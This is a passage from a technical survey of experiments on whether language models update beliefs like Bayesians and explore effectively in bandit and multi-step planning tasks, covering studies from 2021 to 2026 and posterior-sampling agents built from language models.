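Comparing a language model with an exact posterior is difficult because nobody knows its prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way around this. They tested a property that holds for every prior, as long as the order of the observations carries no information. It is called the martingale property:

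P(next observation | data) = P(observation k steps ahead | data)

A Bayesian cannot learn anything by imagining data. With the lever that either always works or never does, an imagined success raises the forecast for the next pull from 1/2 to 1, and an imagined failure lowers it to 0. Each is equally likely, so the average forecast stays at 1/2. If a model's average forecast moves after it generates its own observations, its predictions don't come from any single posterior of this kind.

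The researchers gave six models 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them continue the sequence many times. They checked whether the average drifted and whether later outcomes depended on earlier ones as Bayesian prediction requires. Most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model for continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more common for continuations of 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In a text version with symptoms and diseases, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

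Some of the departure from the Bayesian pattern may come from rare slips that accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step will do so at least once in 63% of continuations of length 100. Falck and colleagues therefore focused on short continuations and removed outliers. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3 on coin tosses.

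Some models also failed to match a Bayesian's uncertainty. As the number of observed tosses grew, the spread of the continuations shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian. GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few tosses, when an agent most needs to explore. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closest to the Bayesian pattern.

A model could fail this test and still predict ordinary text like a good Bayesian. Real sequences of numbers often drift or alternate, and a model that allows for this will not treat a list of coin tosses as unordered. That is not enough for posterior alignment, though, which requires the right forecasts for the environment the agent is in. The failures matter most for planners that use the language model as a simulator, like the second planner of He and colleagues. An option could look better merely because the planner has simulated it for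 longer.

### Belief updating in newer models

Later tests compare each change in a model's beliefs, either stated by the model or read from the network, with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to measure this agreement and found that larger and more capable pretrained models are more consistent with Bayes' rule.

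*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a coefficient of this kind, the correlation between a model's updates and the correct ones, in games with hidden information. In early rounds, the model's internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs it stated, but the coefficient fell over time for both. This decline is a problem for regret analysis, which concerns long runs.

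A correlation also does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation, and one that always moved too far could also have a high one. Updates that are too small mainly delay learning, whereas updates that are too large can make an agent abandon a good action after a little bad luck.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models received evidence from a prosecution or a defence and decided whether to convict. The beliefs of large models correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, and they still deviated from it when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. Large models did follow other updating rules, including biased ones, when the prompt stated the rule and its parameters. So they may do better with an explicit calculation than with a general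 instruction.

The most favourable evidence comes from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Their ProteinWorld test generates new protein classes, hidden attributes and laboratory experiments for each game, with random probabilities connecting them, so a model cannot know the answers from its training. Starting from a given prior, the model repeatedly chooses an experiment, sees the result and states its new probabilities. The researchers compare these with the exact posterior for the same results. They also run a separate Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments, to see how much the model's errors slow discovery. A second test uses the guessing game 20 Questions, with no fixed list of animals or questions.

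Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models computed the given posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more observations. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Older findings that language models cannot update properly therefore don't apply to current models that can calculate.

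This is strong evidence that a planner could meet posterior alignment in a well-specified task. ProteinWorld supplies the prior and a definite list of hypotheses, but in an unfamiliar home or website, the model would have to write down the candidate environments and their probabilities itself. Any mistakes in that list would carry over into the posterior, even if the calculation were exact. The planner would also have to do the calculation while planning. An imitator that only names the next subgoal, as in the theory of He and colleagues, doesn't benefit from a model's ability to work out the posterior when asked.

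Filbry and colleagues measure the error as KL(P, Q), where P is the exact posterior. They chose this direction because it penalises a model for discarding hypotheses too early. To avoid infinite values, they raise every probability to at least one in a million before scoring. A model that dropped a hypothesis with a 1% posterior probability would then have an error of only about 0.08. In the hard example, dropping such a hypothesis would be enough to stop an imitator from discovering z₁ in a run of realistic length. Low average error would be more reassuring alongside a separate check on improbable hypotheses.

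### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Another approach is to train the network on a Bayesian's decisions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) analysed models that Qiu and co-authors trained to recommend flights. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then shown which one the user prefers.

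One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another learned from the user's true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the second 69%. The original model was close to the chance level of one in three. The order of the evidence made no difference to either trained version, as Bayes' rule requires.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear readouts on the networks' middle layers and recovered estimates of the user's preferences from both trained versions, more accurately from the one with Bayesian training. Inserting the Bayesian-trained version's estimates into the other version improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than those of the Bayesian-trained version. Bayesian training had therefore changed both the model's estimates and how it used them.

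The true choices more closely match the theory of He and colleagues, in which the training labels come from experts who know the hidden fact. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training on such labels is enough for a model to weight its choices by the exact posterior. These results suggest that with ordinary amounts of training, a model learns the posterior better from a teacher who is equally uncertain about that fact.

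However, part of the gap may reflect different goals. The Bayesian assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected value, whereas a perfect imitator of user choices would favour the flight most likely to be the user's first choice, even if the user might hate it. The task also requires no exploration, because the assistant sees the user's preferred flight after every round, whatever it recommends. A model could therefore learn to imitate this assistant perfectly and still have linear regret in a bandit problem.

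### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model can also fit its training text perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusions when it acts as an agent. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training records come from an expert who always knows where the prize is, so a model of these records correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

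Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. Its own choice then becomes part of the record, and in the records it has learned from, choosing box 1 means that the prize is there. It now predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still 1/2. The error lies in one factor of Bayes' rule. For an action a and a result o, the two ways of updating are

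expert's action: P(z | a, o) ∝ P(z) · P(a | z) · P(o | z, a)

own action: P(z | do(a), o) ∝ P(z) · P(o | z, a)

The notation do(a) means that the agent set the action itself. The factor P(a | z) belongs in the formula only if whoever chose the action knew something about z. An agent should learn from the results of its own actions but not treat its choice of them as evidence about z.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a bandit problem with five actions. The best action pays 1 with probability 0.75, and each of the others does so with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best action 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that treats its own choices as the expert's therefore counts each choice as six-to-one evidence that the action is best. A failed try is only three-to-one evidence against it, so the odds that an action is best double each time the agent tries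 it and fails.

This explains the results of the simulated runs. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, the agent that made this mistake mostly repeated a wrong action, even though that action had earned poor rewards. The agent that updated correctly explored more and moved towards the best action in all three runs. Three short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt that the mistake caused the difference.

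He and colleagues avoid the problem because the behaviour policy in their training records has no access to z, so the factor P(a | z) is the same for every environment and cancels out. Ordinary next-word training cannot keep expert choices out of the context, because each word the model has to predict becomes part of the context for the next one. The researchers suggest Wikipedia as one source of expert knowledge, but its text has the same problem.

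If informed experts also wrote the contexts, regret in the hard example would be linear even with two environments, as shown earlier. Ortega and colleagues point out that neither more data nor a more flexible network removes the bias. The error term in Theorem 5.7 would not reflect the bias, because it measures distance from the training distribution, which is itself the problem here.

RAFA's forecasts could go wrong in the same way. The relaxed theorem assumes that the pretraining data came from a policy without knowledge of the environment. If the data came from experts, the model would predict that any action in the prompt would work, since an expert would have had a reason for choosing it. In the box example, the model would predict with certainty that each box contained the prize, and the planner would have no reason to prefer one or to look for more information.

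Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model takes its own action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the expert's action, but the model's action goes into the record. This teaches the model that its past choices are uninformed, and the resulting policy amounts to posterior sampling. The method requires an expert who can respond to the model's own mistakes, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts should also weaken the bias, since the actions in those records are its own.

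The bias does little harm when results quickly reveal the environment. For example, opening the box shows the agent what is inside, whatever it believed beforehand. The bias is more dangerous when results are noisy or when, as with the safe subgoal, they give no information about the alternatives.

ProteinWorld partly tests whether a language model treats its own choices as evidence. The model chooses which experiments to run, but the exact posterior depends only on their results. A model that treated its choices as evidence would drift away from that posterior, and reasoning models did not. An agent that acts on its guesses would be a harder test, because the choice of an experiment reveals much less about the answer than the choice to open a box.

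## Bandit experiments on whether language models explore

An agent can update its beliefs perfectly and still never try the action it knows least about, as the greedy Bayesian agent did in the two-action example. Tests of belief updating therefore cannot show whether language models explore, and most researchers who study that question use bandit problems.

In a bandit, an agent's choices change only what it knows, so it doesn't have to plan a sequence of actions. When the options have meaningless labels, it can't rely much on world knowledge either, so an agent that does badly is either exploring poorly or making poor use of what it has found. A model that does badly in a bandit is unlikely to explore well in a harder task, though doing well in a bandit doesn't guarantee that it will.

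### GPT-4 and the five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all models from 2023. In their main task, one of five buttons gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt in each round contained the history so far.

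The 32 prompt designs came from five two-way choices. The story was about either buttons or advertisements, with or without a hint about the need to explore. The prompt listed the history round by round or summarized it as the number of tries and the average reward for each option. The model named one option or gave a probability for each, and it either reasoned in writing first or answered directly.

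Total reward is a poor measure in runs this short. Luck typically moves the average reward over 100 rounds by about 0.05, and the difference between always pressing the best button and never pressing it is only 0.2. The researchers therefore counted "suffix failures", runs where the agent never presses the best button in the second half. Such an agent collects no further evidence about that button, so extra rounds may not help.

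The table compares some of the GPT-4 results with three standard algorithms. UCB is the usual form of optimism, and the greedy algorithm stops exploring after trying each button once. Evenness is how often the agent pressed its least-used button, as a fraction of an equal share. Reward runs from 0 for the worse buttons to 1 for the best one.

| Agent | Suffix failures | Rounds on the button with the highest average | Evenness | Median reward |
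|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, giving probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% | 69% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than all three algorithms, although half of its runs were suffix failures. Some runs settled on the best button very early, and their high rewards masked the lower rewards of the failed runs. In a longer check with 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs were suffix failures, and by then the average reward was clearly lower.

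GPT-4 failed differently when it gave a probability for each button and a program used those probabilities to choose one at random. After 200 rounds, this agent was still pressing all the buttons about equally often, so it kept collecting information without acting on it.

The only configuration that did well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summarised history and written reasoning, and always took the model's most probable output. It had no suffix failures in ten runs of 100 rounds, and one failure across 40 runs of 200 rounds. In nearly every run, the share of rounds in which it chose the best button rose slowly, as it does under posterior sampling.

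Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that the summary was essential, because suffix failures rose to about five in 40 runs when the model saw the raw history instead. The evidence for this is weak, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two prompts worked equally well. Both prompts did far better than the greedy algorithm, which failed in 47% of runs of that length.

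### What short runs say about growth

Regret bounds concern how regret grows over time. Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this growth directly in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*. In most of their tests, the model chose between two actions whose losses, from 0 to 10, changed from round to round. Regret here is the agent's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. The model saw the losses of both actions after every round, so it didn't need to explore. Low regret in this setting means that a model uses information well once it has it.

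The researchers modeled regret as a power of time, where an exponent below 1 suggests sublinear growth. Over 25 rounds, GPT-4's exponents ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 on random losses and on losses that followed a trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B had exponents between 0.72 and 0.99. In repeated games, where the other players' choices set the losses, GPT-4's exponents were between 0.63 and 0.80.

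GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two deliberately difficult sequences. In the first, the better action alternated, with some noise in the losses. In the second, after the model stated its probabilities, the environment assigned a loss of 10 to the action the model favoured. The fitted exponents were about 2 for the first sequence and 1.1 for the second.

Regret cannot keep growing with an exponent of 2, because an agent that loses at most 10 per round cannot have regret that grows faster than linearly in T. That exponent appeared because the gap between the two losses widened during the 25 rounds. Linear regret can also look sublinear over a short run. For example, the average per round of 5 + 0.1t keeps falling, and over the first 100 rounds this regret never appears to grow faster than t^0.67. GPT-4o's exponent on uniformly random losses was 0.47 over 100 rounds and 0.85 over 500, although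 the longer runs also replaced the full history with a summary.

Suffix failures have a similar limitation. Suppose an agent that is stuck on a wrong button has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of trying the best one. It has a 78% chance of going 250 rounds without trying it, which counts as a suffix failure in a 500-round experiment. But the agent will eventually try the best button, much like the imitator in the hard example, whose regret levels off after a long wait.

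If 60% of runs are stuck for good and the gap between the buttons is 0.2, expected regret grows by 0.12 per round and reaches 60 by round 500. The upper bound for posterior sampling with five buttons is about 63 by then, so the two growth rates are still hard to tell apart. By round 10,000, expected regret is 1,200 and the bound is 284. Nobody in these studies ran a language model for that long, partly because including the full history in each prompt makes the total number of prompt tokens grow with the square of the run's length.

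Summaries may have helped GPT-4 with the buttons, but they can also increase regret. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a sequence in which the better action alternates every round for a while and then stays the same until the end. GPT-4 had far higher regret when given a summary than when given the full history, which shows the order of the losses.

### Locking onto one colleague

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) frames delegation as a bandit problem. In each round, an agent passes an arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers, which answer correctly with fixed probabilities, 0.6 and 0.5 in the main test. The prompt lists how often the agent has asked each peer and how often the answer was right, and includes a note that a peer with few tries may be underexplored.

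The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 30 times each, with 50 rounds per run. In most runs, the agent gave nearly all the questions to one peer, often the worse one. UCB used both peers and favored the better one. GPT-5 (2025) explored somewhat more than the other two models in several settings, but it also often settled on one peer too early.

A posterior sampler, by contrast, would split its questions evenly between the peers at first and shift gradually as evidence came in. After 25 questions to each peer, the difference between their observed success rates still has a standard error of 0.14, larger than the true gap of 0.1, so the sampler should still be using both peers in round 50.

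A greedy agent often settles on one peer right away. If the better peer gets its first question wrong and the other gets its first one right, the agent never returns to the better peer, because that peer's average stays at zero. Including ties, the agent gets permanently stuck on the worse peer in at least 29% of runs. The language models' lopsided choices resemble this behavior much more than they resemble posterior sampling.

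However, they are not simply maximising average reward. When one peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, Qwen2.5-7B frequently gave nearly every question to the worse peer. A greedy agent would do so in only about one run in eight. GPT-4 with the basic button prompt pressed the button with the highest average in just 52% of rounds, less often than posterior sampling did, yet it stopped pressing the best button in half its runs. These models seem to repeat earlier choices for reasons other than reward. They would do this if they treated their own choices as expert evidence, the error Ortega and colleagues describe, but neither experiment tests for it.

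A model that locks in early on one option could still be sampling from a posterior that narrows too fast. If the model updated too strongly on its first few results, its posterior would soon put almost all the probability on one option, and sampling would rarely select another. To distinguish this from greedy choice, an experiment would have to record the model's uncertainty as well as its actions.

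Lock-in need not reduce accuracy much. An agent that always asked the worse peer in the main test would lose only five correct answers over 50 rounds. The models also locked in when both peers were equally good, where doing so does not reduce accuracy.

In a further test, the peers succeeded with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the selector was again Qwen2.5-7B. With the ordinary prompt, it finished on the worse peer in half the runs, no better than picking a peer at random and never switching. When the prompt included the UCB formula, this fell to 23%. When a calculator computed the UCB scores and the model only had to choose, it never finished on the worse peer, and regret was half that of the ordinary prompt. So this small model could follow an exploration rule when given the scores, but could not reliably compute them itself.

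Choi and colleagues also tested groups of language models that consult one another on real questions. In a group of four models answering difficult science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions, despite a prompt to balance exploring and exploiting. In a group of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents with different documents, letting the model choose its partner gave higher regret than choosing one at random. Adding an optimistic bonus, computed outside the model, lowered regret in both groups.

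The accompanying theorems show that the version with the bonus has √T regret, up to a logarithmic factor, and include an example where greedy choice has linear regret. The theorems assume fixed average rewards that follow an exactly linear formula, whereas the peers in the group experiments revise their answers as they go.

### Does random sampling count as exploration?

Language models normally pick each token (a word or part of one) at random from a probability distribution, so it might seem that they explore automatically. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature τ, the probability of token a becomes

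P_τ(a) ∝ P(a)^(1/τ)

At temperature 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. If there are only two options and one has a 1% chance at temperature 1, it has about a 9% chance at temperature 2.

Sampling at temperature 1 is good exploration if the model's probability for each action equals the posterior probability that the action is best. It is then posterior sampling, and the randomness fades as evidence builds up. If the probabilities come from habit or wording instead, a higher temperature works more like ε-greedy choice with an untuned exploration rate. It helps the agent stop repeating a bad action, but it also keeps making the agent switch away from a good one.

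*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 in a game about two planets, X and Y, that may hold gold. Some settings also excluded the least probable tokens. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 rounds. The models answered with a single character, so they could not reason in writing first.

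In the symmetric version, both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time. At temperature 0, DeepSeek chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds in 97% of its runs, compared with 95% of runs for Gemini 2.5 and 90% for GPT-4.1. The models nearly always began with planet X, and an early reward there was often enough to keep them choosing it.

Sampling at temperature 1 hardly changed this. After the first rounds, the models still stayed on the same planet after at least 96% of failures. A posterior sampler facing two equal planets would keep visiting both. Even a Bayesian maximiser with a uniform prior over success rates would switch sooner. It would expect visits to an untried planet to succeed half the time, so it would soon leave a planet where only a quarter succeeded.

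The asymmetric version raised planet X's reward rate to 75%. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. This is weak evidence of learning, because they preferred X, the better planet, from the start. Always choosing X would have earned 75 rewards on average, and the models earned about 73 to 74 in their best settings.

At temperature 2, Gemini 2.5 switched planets after a third of its successes. It chose the better planet in only 65% of rounds, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of its answers were invalid, which can directly account for no more than two lost rewards.

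Raising the temperature had a clearer benefit in *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for 500 rounds on a bandit like the one with five buttons. At temperatures 0 and 0.7, 90% of runs were suffix failures and regret was 90. At temperature 1 the model did almost as badly. At 1.5 there were no suffix failures, and regret fell to about 35, compared with 26 for posterior sampling and 18 for UCB. A temperature that started at 2 and fell to 0 did no better, with a regret of 37.

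Random sampling can produce exploration, but in these experiments it was an inefficient substitute for tracking uncertainty. It should work even less well when an action takes several words, because temperature changes one token at a time and may produce the same action in different words or a command the program cannot read. Gurjar and colleagues instead have the model list several distinct actions and then sample among them, more evenly at first and more selectively later. This reduced regret in the bandit to 29.

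### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning before answering increased directed exploration, which means choosing an option because its value is uncertain. With two fixed options and ten rounds, the reasoning models explored about as much as people did. With four options whose values drifted over 300 rounds, people explored more effectively than the models and had the lowest regret.

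The labels on the options matter too. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B on a choice among three options. With random strings as labels, the models mostly explored about as much as UCB. When rewards had no noise, Gemini's regret was 15% of the maximum, the same as UCB's, and Qwen's was 15% to 16%. However, a noise-free bandit is an easy test, because trying each option once reveals the best one.

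The researchers then swapped the labels so that the worst option had the most attractive name. In a task about recommending clothes, OLMo chose an option called "Highest" in every round although it gave the lowest reward, so its regret was 100% of the maximum. Qwen's was 90%. Gemini's was only 22% with this label, but reached 56% when the labels drew on knowledge of clothing and climate.

A label acts much like a prior. If labels are usually accurate, relying on them gives low regret on average but high regret when a label is wrong, just as Bayesian regret can be low while worst-case regret is high. The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative. An ordinary prior about which option is best would not predict this, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the problem unchanged.

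Two studies from autumn 2026 tested more capable models on simulated laboratory work, which is harder than a plain bandit because the model has to search a large set of combinations. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. With reasoning on, the models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet the candidates they favoured were less uncertain than those favoured by any of the statistical methods.

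The models' choices stayed close to candidates already in the prompt, and removing the history restored exploration. Their beliefs also shifted too much in response to new data, which would make a posterior narrow too fast. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped only partly.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 four-letter candidates, most of which do not work. Only the final pick counted, so trying a poor candidate used up only one measurement and had no other penalty. The models used little or no reasoning.

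On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted rules used 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. GPT-6.1 Sol was closest to the scripted rules at 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often picked a winner from a single lucky reading. All five models ended with a slightly worse candidate than the simplest rule. GPT-6.1 Sol beat that rule on one of two real protein datasets, though the margin was uncertain.

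Noise does not explain most of the repeats. The three models with the highest share of repeated measurements still spent at least half their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats in all three, so part of the problem was that they had run out of new candidates to suggest. This kind of failure may be common in open-ended tasks, but a bandit experiment that lists the available actions cannot detect it.

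GPT-6.1 Sol is the most recent model in any of these experiments, and it ran with little or no reasoning. How the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 behave in a long, noisy bandit is still an open question. A model that recognises the problem and can run code could run UCB, which would remove the difficulty Qwen2.5-7B had with the formula. But if the task didn't mention bandits, the model would still have to notice that it calls for such a rule.

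## Experiments with agents that plan over many steps

An agent in a bandit problem can learn something about an action by trying it once. In longer tasks, it may need to take several correct steps in a row before it sees anything useful, so it has to plan as well as explore. When it fails, its behavior may not show whether it planned poorly or explored poorly.

### RAFA's own benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested RAFA on four text-based tasks, with models that are now several generations old. On 100 of the harder Game of 24 puzzles, RAFA with GPT-4 solved 89% when its search kept one line of play at each stage and 93% when it kept two. Tree of Thoughts, which searches through lines of reasoning without feedback from the game, solved 73% and 81% with the same settings. Reflexion solved 21%.

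RAFA used Tree of Thoughts as its planner here, so its gain of 12 to 16 points over Tree of Thoughts alone roughly measures how much the game's feedback helped. Reflexion had feedback but no search, which suggests most of RAFA's lead over it came from searching ahead.

In ALFWorld, RAFA completed 133 of 134 household tasks (99.25%), compared with 124 (92.54%) for Reflexion. The agent ran on a version of GPT-3, but GPT-4 wrote a summary after each failed episode. Because full histories did not fit into the prompt, only Critic received these summaries. Model, which predicts the results of actions, was given only the current episode. The theorem is about forecasts that improve with the whole memory buffer, which the forecasts in this experiment did not use.

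BlocksWorld asks the agent to rearrange blocks into a given pattern. RAFA was tested with two versions of Vicuna, an open model. Within eight rounds of learning, it solved over half of the four-step tasks with the 13-billion-parameter version and over 80% with the 33-billion-parameter version. On six-step tasks, it solved over 40% with the smaller version and over 50% with the larger one after 20 rounds.

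The tic-tac-toe experiment comes closest to showing a learning curve. RAFA played second against GPT-4 and won 10% of the time in its first game, 50% by its fifth and 100% by its seventh. Perfect play by both sides gives a draw, so RAFA had learned to exploit GPT-4's mistakes.

None of these experiments tests the square-root theorem. They mostly report success rates instead of regret. The agent's rule for refreshing its plans varied by task and was never the entropy rule in the proof, and nobody knows the planning error of its prompted search. More importantly, the experiments don't test the theorem's weakest assumption, which is that the agent learns what it needs to know about the optimal policy by pursuing reward. Testing it would require a good option that the agent has no reason to try, like the risky subgoal in the hard example. These benchmarks were not designed to include such an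 option, and in most of them the agent can discover the mistakes that matter through ordinary attempts at the task.

### Posterior sampling with language models as its parts

Arumugam and Griffiths chose tasks where exploration is the main difficulty. They had language models carry out the steps of an existing algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, whereas most designers of LLM agents ask a model to explore or hope that it will imitate an exploration algorithm from examples.

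The agent's beliefs are a piece of text that describes what it knows about the environment, what it does not know, and how uncertain it is. Each episode then has three stages:

1. A sampling model reads the beliefs and writes down one specific hypothesis about how the environment works.
2. An acting model chooses actions as if this hypothesis were true, until the episode ends.
3. An updating model reads the record of the episode and rewrites the beliefs.

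In Wordle, for example, the unknown is a five-letter word. The sampling model proposes a word that fits the clues so far, the acting model enters it one letter at a time, and the updating model records which letters were right, misplaced or absent. None of the models is prompted to explore. Exploration comes from the random draw, and keeping the same hypothesis for the whole episode avoids the indecision of the BAIL planner in the corridor.

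The text can take the form of a probability distribution. If the initial beliefs describe a button's success rate as "Beta(1,1)", the uniform prior, the model that updates them starts to count successes and failures without further instruction. But the resulting text only describes a posterior, and nothing guarantees that the models treat it correctly.

The bandit experiment shows where this can go wrong. Arumugam and Griffiths used the same five buttons as Krishnamurthy and colleagues, over 100 rounds, with GPT-4o in all three roles. Suppose a button has given a reward in three of five tries. The exact posterior for its success rate has a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so exact sampling would often give values like 0.4 or 0.7. If the language model outputs a value close to 0.57 every time, the procedure becomes greedy. This is roughly what happened, since even at temperature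 1, the samples in many runs favoured the button with the most successes so far.

Raising the sampling model's temperature to 1.2 brought the agent much closer to exact posterior sampling, and its regret was even lower than the exact algorithm's. This result comes from 20 short runs, and Arumugam and Griffiths warn against claiming superiority on that basis. A practical weakness is that a designer would have to find the right temperature for each model and task.

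### Locks, words and customer complaints

For tasks in natural language, they compared their agent with In-Context Policy Iteration, In-Context Reinforcement Learning and Reflexion, each of which has a counterpart in the theory. In-Context Policy Iteration uses language models to predict transitions and rewards and then takes the action with the highest predicted value, much as RAFA does. In-Context Reinforcement Learning includes each past episode in the prompt with a fixed probability. When that probability is below one, the random omissions are supposed to vary the agent's behaviour, an idea similar to the bootstrap that Liu and colleagues suggested.

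The first task was a combination lock with three different digits, which allows 720 codes. The agent had eight attempts, and after each digit it learned whether that digit was right, misplaced or absent. The second task was Wordle, with six attempts. In both tasks, the posterior sampler had the lowest regret of the language-model agents.

The reward-predicting agent never saw a reward in these tasks, so its predictions gave it nothing to maximise and it chose at random. Leaving out past episodes made the second baseline worse on the lock, as expected if those episodes contained clues. In its early notes, Reflexion recommended trying untested digits or letters but didn't explain how. Its notes became specific only once little uncertainty remained.

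Arumugam and Griffiths also replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and every agent improved in Wordle. However, the best baseline with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than the posterior sampler with GPT-4o. Forty runs are too few to show that the two were equally good, but the result suggests that a suitable algorithm can make up for considerably weaker reasoning.

The customer-service task shows how much depends on the prior. The agent had 20 turns to resolve a complaint by asking questions or proposing solutions, with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the judge. GPT-4o also wrote the prior, a list of possible causes with a probability for each. Sometimes the list omitted the true cause, and a Bayesian agent can never recover from that because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

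Even with this flawed prior, the posterior sampler was not significantly worse than the baselines. When the researchers ensured that the list included the true solution and let GPT-4o assign its probability, the posterior sampler did far better than the baselines. This result helps diagnose the problem, but it is not a fair comparison because nobody can add the right answer to the list in a real deployment.

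### The river

The most informative experiment uses RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration. The agent starts at the downstream end of a short river. Swimming downstream always works, and at the starting point it gives a reward of 0.005. Swimming upstream succeeds only 35% of the time, and sometimes the current pushes the agent back. The upstream end gives a reward of 1.

To save money, Arumugam and Griffiths shortened the usual river from six positions to three, with six steps per episode. Staying at the start earns at most 0.03 per episode, so one upstream reward is worth more than 30 episodes of staying there. But an agent that tries to swim upstream will usually fail at first, and it has to recognise that a failed attempt does not mean swimming upstream is impossible.

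With GPT-4o, the posterior sampler's regret was nearly linear. The updating model had difficulty maintaining the long text that described every transition, and it occasionally dropped one. If the missing transition was on the way upstream, the agent stopped making progress. The acting model also made mistakes even when the sampled hypothesis was accurate, for instance by misreading its probabilities.

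Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, made the agent's regret sublinear and comparable to that of the classical algorithm, which does the same calculations with exact statistics. The comparison covered 40 runs of the language-model agent and 1,000 of the classical one.

Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini hardly helped Reflexion, which tended to give up after failed attempts and take the small reward. In-Context Reinforcement Learning with GPT-4o found the best policy by luck in just over a quarter of its runs and fell back on the small reward in 60%. It did worse with o1-mini. The low regret therefore required both the stronger model and the algorithm.

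With one more position in the river and 20 steps per episode, however, the o1-mini agent went back to linear regret. Its beliefs narrowed too slowly, and its samples often included nonexistent transitions with imaginary rewards. Even when its hypothesis was nearly correct, the acting model also failed to infer that swimming the whole length of the river was worth more than repeatedly collecting the small reward.

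This failure fits the theory, since a constant planning error also makes RAFA's bound grow linearly with time. Regret curves alone would not reveal whether planning or exploration was at fault, but Arumugam and Griffiths could tell because their agent writes down its beliefs, hypothesis and actions separately.

They expect stronger models to overcome the problem, as o1-mini did on the shorter river, which is plausible since both GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024. A program could also avoid much of the problem by keeping the counts itself and running value iteration on the sampled hypothesis, which is easy for a river with four positions. For a task like customer service, where nobody can list the states, the language models would still have to do the tracking and planning.

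### What posterior sampling never tries

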